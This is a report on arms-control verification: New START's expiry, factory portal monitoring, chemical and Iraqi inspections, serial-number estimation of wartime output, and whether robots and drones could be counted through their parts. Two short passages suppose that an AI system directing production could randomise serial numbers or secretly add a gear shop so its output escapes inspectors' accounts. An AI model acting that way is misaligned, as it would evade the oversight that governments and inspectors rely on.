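In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times that he was willing to let the treaty expire and would make a better agreement. He wanted the new agreement to include China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads, well below the American and Russian stockpiles, and China refuses to negotiate limits while the gap is so large.

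The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, as CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reported. But Trump turned down the offer of a joint commitment, and neither side now has a right to check on the other. The promise not to interfere with satellites ended with the treaty, as did the State Department's duty to send Congress a yearly report on Russian compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* recommends that Congress restore that requirement.

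Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no limits or timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early talks on nuclear disarmament.

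The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the summit a missed opportunity. It notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor treaty.

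Any new agreement may have to work without visiting inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which countries would agree to let one another count their missile launchers and bombers by satellite. For example, a country might open its silo doors at an agreed time. This could work for counting launchers, but it would be much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile.

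### What the data never showed

Even when both sides followed the rules, the lists covered only part of each arsenal. Christopher Yeaw, an American arms control official, divided American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces into six groups, one long-range and one shorter-range for each country, and said the treaty had captured "only two blocks out of six", RFE/RL reported. China had never joined, and no limit applied to any of the three countries' shorter-range weapons. Yeaw described the gaps fairly, but they were a reason to add to the treaty, and letting it expire removed the limits on the two groups it had covered.

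Inspectors also had no right to visit sites that Russia had not declared, so they could not have checked an unlisted warehouse for a secret missile. The United States relied on intelligence to find any such missiles, and could be fairly confident in it because a long-range missile is around 20 metres long, needs specialised launchers and crews, and comes from one of a handful of factories. Small drones have none of these features, so a hidden stock would be harder to detect.

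Warheads in storage did not count towards any limit, and the lists did not report them. Both countries kept many, and could put them on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add:

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to about 400 | about 400 | slow; refilling 50 empty American silos would take years |
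| Submarine missiles | realistically 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | many months for the American fleet |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds | days or weeks for American weapons already at bomber bases |

Together these could nearly double both arsenals without either country building a new warhead. The federation thinks full loading is highly unlikely, partly because it would leave commanders with less choice of targets. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load more warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

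New START inspections gave some warning of a race to load stored warheads onto missiles, because inspectors could see whether the number of warheads on a missile had gone up. They could not see how many warheads were in storage. Dual-use robots doing civilian work would be a similar reserve, and a list of only military robots would omit them.

The data also gave little indication of how fast either country could build missiles. The notices of missiles leaving the factory covered only solid-fuel missiles, and they showed how many had left, not how many the factory could make. Suppose Russia's plant at Votkinsk sent out 20 missiles a year. The Americans would have received notices for 20 whether the plant could make 20 or 100. The treaty also did not limit how many spare missiles a country could build and store, as long as it declared them. A full list every six months was frequent enough for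 missiles built by the dozen, but it might not be for the output of robot factories. Under the 1991 treaty, American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk's gate until December 2009. New START replaced that arrangement with the 48-hour notices.

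## Have inspectors ever monitored factories?

From July 1988 to December 2009, American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what came out of its gates. Other inspectors have visited chemical plants around the world since 1997, and in the 1990s the United Nations monitored a large part of Iraq's industry.

### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled three types of these missiles, including the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. The easiest difference to measure was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87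 m in an SS-20 and 3.07 m in an SS-25. Satellites could not detect this difference inside a closed railcar, so the two governments agreed to portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything that leaves a factory through its gates.

Under the INF Treaty, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. These terms are described in *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how the Americans there patrolled a 4.7 km perimeter and always worked in pairs. They watched every vehicle leave, but measured only those large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could pick a missile at random and look inside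 its canister.

Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. FAS puts the traffic there at 400 to 500 vehicles a week. The inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether any load was as big as the first stage of the banned Pershing II missile, which was 3.68 m long and 1.02 m across.

The Americans' most important instrument was CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage inside a closed railcar. Technicians did not finish installing it until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived, according to FAS. In March a missile left the plant before the two sides agreed the machine was ready. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, calls the quarrel a rare low point for the treaty.

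Without the X-ray machine, the Americans depended heavily on the eight random openings. If the plant shipped 50 missiles a year and five were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters, opening eight canisters would find at least one SS-20 about 60% of the time. With only one SS-20 among the 50, the chance would be 16%. X-raying every railcar should find the SS-20s in both cases.

Monitoring even one plant took a lot of people and equipment. At Votkinsk, the Soviet side built three dormitories and an office building, and the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of furnishings and equipment. In Utah, the Soviet inspectors' housing complex, which had a swimming pool and a tennis court, cost $1.6 million. The treaty required each government to pay for its own inspectors' housing.

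The 1991 START treaty also provided for portal monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that complying with the treaty and inspecting under it would cost the United States $100 million to $390 million a year. It listed permanent monitoring of factories as one reason START would cost more than the other agreements it studied.

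START monitoring began at Votkinsk in January 1995 to count missiles as well as identify them. Inspectors could not use X-rays under START, but they measured each canister, looked inside, and recorded the unique identifier of every new SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon agency that ran the site, also describes a post at Pavlograd in Ukraine that closed after five months.

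Portal monitoring gave the Americans a far better missile count than satellites had. The Congressional Research Service explains that satellites could not watch a plant all the time and analysts struggled to tell which vehicles carried missiles. No public record shows a banned SS-20 leaving through the Votkinsk gate. But the inspectors watched only one gate, and the service acknowledges that the Soviets, with a determined effort, could still have produced and hidden some extra missiles.

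Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ran out, and monitoring under START ended with that treaty in December 2009. Russia did not want factory monitoring in New START. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) cites a source close to the talks as saying that Russian inspectors had not monitored any American plant since 2001. Washington wanted to keep its inspectors at Votkinsk, but according to Brookings' *The End of START* (2009), it seemed to care more about receiving test-flight data.

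The United States could risk giving way because it had counted Russia's missiles for 15 years, and because production had fallen from dozens a year in the 1980s to six or seven a year. Some Republicans objected. One Senate aide told The Washington Times (2009) that Russia could now deploy hundreds of missiles without the Americans knowing. That does not seem to have happened, since the State Department was still confident 15 years later that Russia had not gone far over its limits.

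Portal monitoring suits a plant that ships a few large products. A humanoid robot would have been too small for the inspectors at Magna to measure. A plant that kept its robots to build more robots, or to enlarge itself, would send nothing out through the gate. Inspectors there would learn more from checking what went in, which the INF inspectors had no reason to do.

### The chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and nearly every state has joined it. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients also go into plastics, inks and medicines. The convention therefore sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets looser limits for those with more civilian uses. For most chemicals in each group, the limits are:

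| Group | Example | Yearly amount a site must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, a nerve agent | over 100 g | every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | over 1 tonne | over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, used in plastics | over 30 tonnes | over 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | many | over 200 tonnes | over 200 tonnes |

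Each government collects declarations from its companies and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which then picks sites to visit. According to DESNZ (2016), the British ministry that advises companies on these visits, most but not all declared sites are eligible for inspection. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant. They compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

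Companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, so the convention provides for "managed access". The hosts may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. If they keep inspectors out of a room, they must try to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. A robot manufacturer would probably want similar terms.

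Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were eligible, so an average site could expect a visit about once every 20 years. Schedule 2 plants were inspected more often. This rate is high enough to encourage companies to keep honest records but much too low to catch a factory that changes its products in six months.

The convention has worked best at weapons factories that governments admitted to having. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, 14 states declared 97 such factories, and by August 2025 they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. The OPCW regularly revisits the converted plants that are still subject to checks, because they could be converted back.

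For undeclared sites, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place it suspects, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it could have five days to clean up. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, much as the inspectors at Votkinsk did.

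No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's member states asked its staff in 2003 and 2008 to stay ready for one, and the director-general was still reporting on their readiness in July 2025 (OPCW 2025). Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury but did not demand to see a Russian laboratory.

An accuser has good reasons not to demand an inspection. It may have to reveal how it knows about the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, though probably less each year that nobody uses it. A government that suspected a company on its own territory would have less to lose by inspecting it.

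The Salisbury attack also showed a weakness of lists. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. The convention's members did not add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2020. Using one as a weapon had always been illegal, but until then companies and laboratories did not have to declare making one. A list of dangerous machines would have the same problem, and would go out of date faster if AI systems were designing new ones.

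### Watching a whole country's industry

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles with a range over 150 km. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Tucker (1996) divides the work into three phases, in which inspectors discovered what Iraq had, destroyed the weapons and the plants that made them, and then monitored the civilian industry that could make more. Iraq did not accept the monitoring plan until November 1993.

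Inspectors in Iraq listed the dual-use equipment at several hundred sites, including breweries, vaccine plants, pesticide factories and machine shops. They tagged important machines so they would notice if one was moved, and put video cameras in some of the plants. Aircraft photographed the sites. Each item stayed on the list until Iraq used it up, got rid of it or could no longer make it work. In a 1995 report on the monitoring plan, the United Nations stressed that none of these measures would be enough on its own.

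The last part of the plan was a system of import notices, which United Nations (1995) set out and the Security Council approved in 1996. Both Iraq and the exporting country had to report any sale of listed equipment, so Iraq could hide a purchase only if the seller also failed to report it.

Purchase records exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq said that its plant at Al-Hakam made animal feed, and inspectors who visited from 1991 could not prove otherwise. Suppliers' records then showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, which made this nearly 200 years' supply, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it also admitted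 putting them into bombs and missile warheads. Iraq demolished Al-Hakam under UN supervision in 1996.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. Most governments assumed that Iraq had used those four years to rearm. After the invasion of 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active programme to make them. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had given up on biological weapons after losing Al-Hakam.

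The monitoring had therefore worked, helped by trade sanctions that kept Iraq short of money and parts. UNMOVIC (2006), the body that replaced UNSCOM, judged that import monitoring had given a high degree of confidence that Iraq was not diverting listed goods to weapons. Iraq's clearest violation dates mostly from the years without inspectors, when it smuggled in missile engines and built the Al-Samoud 2, a missile that could fly further than the 150 km limit. Inspectors discovered this within months of returning and had destroyed most of the missiles before they left in March 2003.

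But the inspectors could not show that Iraq had nothing left. In January 1999 the Dutch and Slovenian ambassadors sent the Security Council UNSCOM's last full accounts, which listed unresolved items such as about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas (Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999*). Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so the inspectors could not account for all of them. The plutonium accounts at Tokai also had gaps, but in Iraq's case the American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and went to war.

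Iraq accepted these inspections only because it had lost a war and wanted the sanctions lifted, and it still often blocked inspectors. UNSCOM lost its reputation for independence in early 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government could instead impose similar monitoring on its own companies as a condition of a licence.

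Iraq was also easier to monitor than a large industrial country would be. It bought most of its advanced machinery abroad, so import notices covered much of what inspectors needed to track. Such notices would reveal far less about China, which makes much of its own machinery.

The lists lost their value once nobody checked them. In October 2004, RFE/RL reported that Iraq was exporting tons of scrap metal, including missile engines and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons.

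### The weapons programme inside Soviet medicine

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and does not require countries to declare their factories. The Soviet Union was among the first countries to sign it, along with the United States and Britain, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly two decades.

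Most of the Soviet biological weapons programme was inside civilian industry. Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told the US Congress that it employed more than half of the programme's staff (Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). A small directorate of the army's General Staff ran the military part, according to the University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2013).

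Western governments had some warning. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk after a military plant released spores into the air. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and American officials could not prove they were lying. The first good evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Alibek defected in 1992 and described much more.

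Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, so a large staff did not guarantee an early leak. Most knew only their own part. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, which is one reason historians still know less about the military half.

Inspections might not have settled the matter either. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes after Pasechnik's revelations. They saw large fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts said the work was for defence. The visitors did not believe this, but nothing they saw forced the hosts to admit otherwise. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

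Some of the factories also had no large stock for inspectors to find. Alibek had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which he said could make 300 tonnes of anthrax within ten months of an order from Moscow. Until the order came, it could pass as a pesticide or medicine plant. An inspector there would have needed to ask why a civilian plant had so much spare capacity, and why it had equipment for drying and milling bacteria. Inspectors could ask similar questions about a robot factory whose customers needed only a tenth of what it could make.

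### Counting German tanks by their serial numbers

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the American embassy in London used the numbers on captured equipment to estimate the output of German factories that the Allies could not visit. Manufacturers had put the numbers there to trace faulty parts and supply the right spares.

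Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the enemy captures a few at random. The highest number captured is probably a little below the total. The best guess is that the gap above it is as large as the average gap between the captured numbers, which gives

N = m + m/k − 1

where N is the estimated total, m is the highest number captured and k is how many were captured. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives an example in which somebody has 15 numbers, the highest of them 242. The estimate is 242 + 242/15 − 1, or about 257, and the true total was 271.

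The typical error is about N/k, which is around 7% of the total with 15 numbers and around 1% with 100. These percentages are the same for a thousand tanks or a million, so a small sample can be enough to estimate a very large output.

Real serial numbers had gaps. The German authorities gave each manufacturer blocks of numbers, and when a design changed, the remaining numbers in a block of a hundred often went unused. The analysts noticed that more captured Mark I tanks had numbers ending in 00 to 25 than in 76 to 100, and used this pattern to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped.

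Parts with simpler numbering could give a good estimate of production from very few tanks. In early 1944 the Allies had two captured Panthers, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. Each tyre carried the number of its mould. On one of the tanks, about 20 tyres came from the same company, and the highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 80 moulds, which was also the analysts' estimate. They did the same for the other tyre makers, asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, and concluded that Germany was making about 270 Panthers a month. German records later showed that Germany made 276 in February 1944.

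After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the analysts' figures for monthly tank production with German records and with what Allied intelligence had believed in August 1942:

| Month | From serial numbers | Allied intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Allied analysts also used serial numbers to estimate German tyre production in early 1943 at 175,500 a month. The true average for the year was 186,100, while other Allied estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million. Intelligence officers had been working from contradictory reports by prisoners and agents, and had tended to believe whichever seemed reasonable.

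Some of the estimates were badly wrong. For June and July 1944, the analysts estimated that Germany had made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs, but the real figure was probably no more than 6,000. They had counted parts, and a shortage of sheet metal had kept the factories from assembling them. They also underestimated the output of assault guns by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943. One collector was known for favoring Panther tanks, and the field teams had not bothered to collect the assault guns' serial numbers.

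The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, but Germany had made about 1,900. Most of the rockets left out of the estimate had a separate set of serial numbers, and Germany had used them up in tests, so they never landed where the Allies could examine them. Such an estimate would also leave out robots that never left their owner's warehouse.

A producer can also defeat serial-number analysis. After 1940 Germany replaced the manufacturers' names on its tanks with three-letter codes, but the analysts broke them, partly because army inspectors kept using the same personal stamps. Serial numbers had to stay in order so that mechanics could look up spare parts in a printed catalogue. With a computer database, a factory can give its products random numbers and still find the right part, and an AI system running the factory could make the change quickly. It would have less control over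 the numbers on motors and chips bought from other companies.

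## Could inspectors count robots, drones and their parts?

The analysts who estimated German tank production knew what they were counting. Nuclear inspectors do too, because every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium. But a robot is mostly steel, aluminium, copper, plastic and ordinary electronics, so governments would have to agree on what to count before inspectors could keep accounts of robots. This unit of account could be a finished weapon, a whole robot, or a part that every robot needs.

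### Counting heavy weapons in Europe

The largest attempt to count non-nuclear weapons was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990. It limited five classes of heavy weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

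Inspectors could check several of the treaty's definitions with a tape measure. The treaty text, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined a tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and had a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm calibre. Artillery had to have a calibre of at least 100 mm.

Each country declared its holdings once a year, and in the treaty's final phase it had to let other members inspect 15% of its declared units and storage sites annually. Teams of up to nine people had to give at least 36 hours' notice of their arrival and could spend up to 48 hours at a declared site (*Protocol on Inspection*, Federation of American Scientists copy). Inspectors could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse such a search but not a visit to a declared site, according to an American commentary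 (*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, Federation of American Scientists).

Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, credits the treaty with eliminating more than 72,000 weapons and enabling more than 5,500 inspections. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, writes that estimates of the weapons eliminated start at about 50,000, depending on the years counted. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in December 2007 and left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it. Graef blames the collapse on disagreement about Russia's place in Europe but still considers the treaty a great success.

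However, two of its rules would leave serious gaps in a treaty on robots. First, the limits did not apply to weapons that were still in production, so a tank counted only after it left the factory. Second, other members could ask a country to explain its exempt weapons if it reported unusually many of them in more than two yearly declarations in a row. By the third declaration, a stock that doubled every year would be four times as large as at the first.

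Escorts could also keep inspectors out of any building or room whose only entrances were personnel doors no wider than two metres. The rule made sense for tanks, which could not fit through such doors, but a humanoid robot or a crate of drones could.

### Why drones and robots do not fit the definitions

The CFE Treaty's definition of a combat aircraft doesn't mention a pilot or a minimum size. Read literally, it would cover a hand-launched fixed-wing drone that drops a grenade, so the drone would count toward an alliance's limit of 6,800 combat aircraft, just as a bomber would. A four-rotor drone that dropped the same grenade would probably be a "combat support helicopter", which the treaty did not limit.

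Governments have also disagreed about whether larger drones count as missiles. Russia argued that the INF Treaty's ban on medium-range missiles should cover long-range drones, and the United States said that drones were not missiles, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's online course unit *Uncrewed military systems*. The consortium calls the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states, the most relevant existing regime for military drones. Its members normally refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and they require a licence to export drones that carry less over that distance. Small battlefield drones fly much shorter distances, and the regime covers only exports, so it does not limit how many drones a country makes for itself. No binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones, according to the Stockholm International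 Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*.

A better definition might not help, because owners can convert a drone from one use to another. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, points out that a drone's owner can often remove its weapons and replace its software, so an inspector sees only how it is equipped that day. A large payload used to suggest a military purpose, but civilian drones now carry heavy loads too. He thinks that in some cases nobody will be certain a drone is a weapon until somebody uses it as one.

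Drones are also hard to trace. Ginn, in a 2026 article for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, explains that a builder can lawfully buy motors, batteries, processors and flight controllers from different suppliers and assemble them into a weapon. Because the owner can replace the frame, controller and software separately, a drone has no core part that carries its serial number for life, as a rifle's receiver does.

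The CFE Treaty partly addressed dual use with a category it called "look-alikes". These vehicles had the chassis of an armoured troop carrier but no large gun, and had been altered so that they could not carry a squad of soldiers. Countries had to declare them, but they did not count towards the treaty's limits. Inspectors could also look inside trainer aircraft that a country had reclassified as unarmed.

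Governments could require factories to declare civilian robots in the same way. But a warehouse robot might need only new software and a rifle to become a weapon, while turning a look-alike back into a troop carrier takes a workshop and some time.

### Proposals for adapting arms control

Alwardt reviews several ways to deal with this, the simplest of which is to count unmanned tanks and aircraft in the existing classes. Graef thinks any new European treaty must cover unmanned weapons, and Simonet suggests CFE's definitions and inspections could inspire a ceasefire agreement in Ukraine. Using the existing classes would work for a pilotless fighter, but a treaty that counted only large weapons would miss most of the drones used there.

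Inspectors could instead score each machine on its speed, range, payload, armour and degree of autonomy. Alwardt doubts that governments would let outsiders examine their software. A host could also deliberately make its drones perform badly in a demonstration. Large numbers of machines would overwhelm the inspectors.

He also proposes rules of use, such as keeping armed drones out of cities or leaving certain decisions to people. Such rules avoid the problem of definition, but they do not limit how many drones a country can build. Another option is to ban some weapons before anyone fields them, as governments did with blinding lasers. *The US and Russia can lead the way in banning nuclear-armed drones*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, proposes such a ban. Inspectors might check it with radiation detectors like those used under New START, but it would not limit drones with ordinary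 explosives.

The proposal that best fits a buildup is to control important components. Alwardt suggests an international system that tracks trade in them, so that other governments would take it as a warning if one buyer acquired a critical combination. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a particular machine is a weapon. But they would need a choke-point component, an essential part that few suppliers make.

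### Following the gearboxes in 100,000 robots

For humanoid robots, the best candidate is probably the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Denain and Rivière compared the parts a humanoid needs with what the world makes. Cameras, bearings and batteries are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would barely affect supply. Reducers run out first:

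| Type of reducer | Typical joint | World output a year | Number per humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thighs | about 3 million | 6 |
| Cycloidal | elbows | about 2 million | 4 |
| Strain wave | wrists and fingers | about 12 million | 12 |

A declared plant making 100,000 humanoids a year, about six times what the world made in 2025, would need about 1.1 million square feet at Epoch's figure of 0.09 robots per square foot per year. That is some 14 football pitches, large enough to see even in free satellite images.

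As a check on this density, the Chinese manufacturer EngineAI (2026) says its new Shenzhen plant covers about 12,000 square metres and can deliver 10,000 humanoids a year, or about 0.08 per square foot. But it also says a robot can leave the line every 15 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 robots take 2,500 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift a day, six days a week, for a year. If the line ran day and night, it would make about 35,000 a year.

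A plant declared at 100,000 might therefore be able to make 350,000 without new construction. Roof area can also be much smaller than floor area. A humanoid pilot line in Beijing occupies five floors, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). If the declared plant were also spread over five floors, its roof would cover only about 220,000 square feet.

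Counting planetary reducers would reveal extra shifts. To make 100,000 robots, the plant needs 600,000 reducers, a fifth of world output. If inspectors counted the crates coming in and found 2.1 million reducers, they would know that the plant was making about 350,000 robots or hoarding parts. This check on correctness could be fairly exact because inspectors only have to count deliveries to one site. Repairs would make it slightly less exact, since spare reducers also arrive in crates.

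Checking completeness is much harder. To find an undeclared plant, inspectors would have to balance the whole world's reducers, much as the IAEA balances a plant's plutonium:

unexplained reducers = world output − reducers in declared robots − reducers in other products − additions to stocks

As with material unaccounted for (MUF), the balance would never be exactly zero. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 5% of world output, or 150,000 planetary reducers. Under the IAEA's rule of thumb, inspectors could reliably detect only a gap above 3.29 standard deviations, or about 490,000 reducers. That is enough for 82,000 robots, so they could reliably detect a hidden plant only if it were nearly as big as the declared one.

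With the alarm set so that it goes off falsely 5% of the time, the chances of detecting smaller plants are:

| Undeclared humanoids a year | Planetary reducers used | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 11% |
| 25,000 | 150,000 | 26% |
| 50,000 | 300,000 | 64% |
| 82,000 | 492,000 | 95% |

Ten thousand robots, about as many as the soldiers in a small army division, would barely affect the accounts.

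### What the estimate depends on

The threshold of 82,000 robots assumes a 5% error in the inspectors' estimate of supply, and it is proportional to that error. The smallest number of undeclared robots they could reliably detect in a year would be about 16,000 with a 1% error and about 165,000 with a 10% error. Five percent is probably optimistic without access to manufacturers' records. Denain and Rivière found little public data on the output of servo motors, roller screws and other robot parts, and figures for reducers are unlikely to be much better.

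Inspectors could improve the estimate by keeping a separate account of cycloidal reducers. With the same 5% error, this account gives the same threshold of 82,000 robots, because making 100,000 robots would also use a fifth of the world's output of these reducers. If the errors in the two accounts are independent, combining them lowers the threshold to about 58,000. If both accounts omit the same unknown suppliers, combining them won't help.

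The method gets weaker as output grows, a problem that large plutonium plants also have. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. If the error stayed at 5%, four times the output would raise the threshold to about 330,000 robots, and thirty times the output to about 2.5 million.

The number of reducers per robot also matters. Epoch's figure of six planetary reducers is for a cheap to mid-range humanoid. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total, which would make them easier to track. Anyone trying to avoid detection would build robots with simple grippers, perhaps on wheels instead of legs. If these needed only three planetary reducers each, 165,000 robots a year could escape notice.

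The most serious weakness is that a robot maker could cut its own gears. Denain and Rivière note that reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres needed for computer chips, and that makers do not need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already entering a business that Japanese companies used to lead. An AI system that directed production at a large engineering company might be able to add a gear shop, and its reducers would be missing from the world balance because nobody had reported making or buying them. Computing chips are much harder to make in secret, which makes them a better choke point, though counting them reveals less about the number of robots.

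### Drones have no scarce part

The same calculation shows that inspectors could not monitor small drones by counting cameras. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year. If inspectors knew that figure to within 5%, they could reliably detect missing cameras only if at least about 1.15 billion were missing. At one camera each, that is enough for about 70 times as many drones as the world made in 2025.

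Counting finished drones would work better, but still badly. Output was about 16 million in 2025, so an estimate with a 5% error could miss up to 2.6 million, more than the yearly output of small piloted attack drones that the war in Ukraine brought about. Denain and Rivière think propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit drone production, but they say manufacturers can expand propeller output much more easily than reducer output. They consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable by the end of 2030.

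Nobody has a good figure for the existing stock either. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium says it has become almost impossible, at least from public sources, to track which countries have bought military drones, and that several projects that tried have stopped. According to Ginn, an Italian prosecutor warned in July 2026 that mafia groups were adding drones from the Ukraine war's black market to their weapons. Inspectors cannot balance accounts if they do not know the starting stock and cannot see the losses.

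Inspectors could also track explosives, because most small drones need a charge to do much damage and governments already license explosives. But mines and quarries use millions of tonnes a year, and a hundred thousand drones with 1 kg charges would need only 100 tonnes. That amount could go missing from a large mine's records without being noticed.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

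New START's full lists came out every six months and CFE's every year. Whether that is frequent enough depends on how fast the stock grows:

| Stock doubles every | Growth in one month | Growth in six months | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6% | 41% | 2 times |
| 6 months | 12% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 26% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

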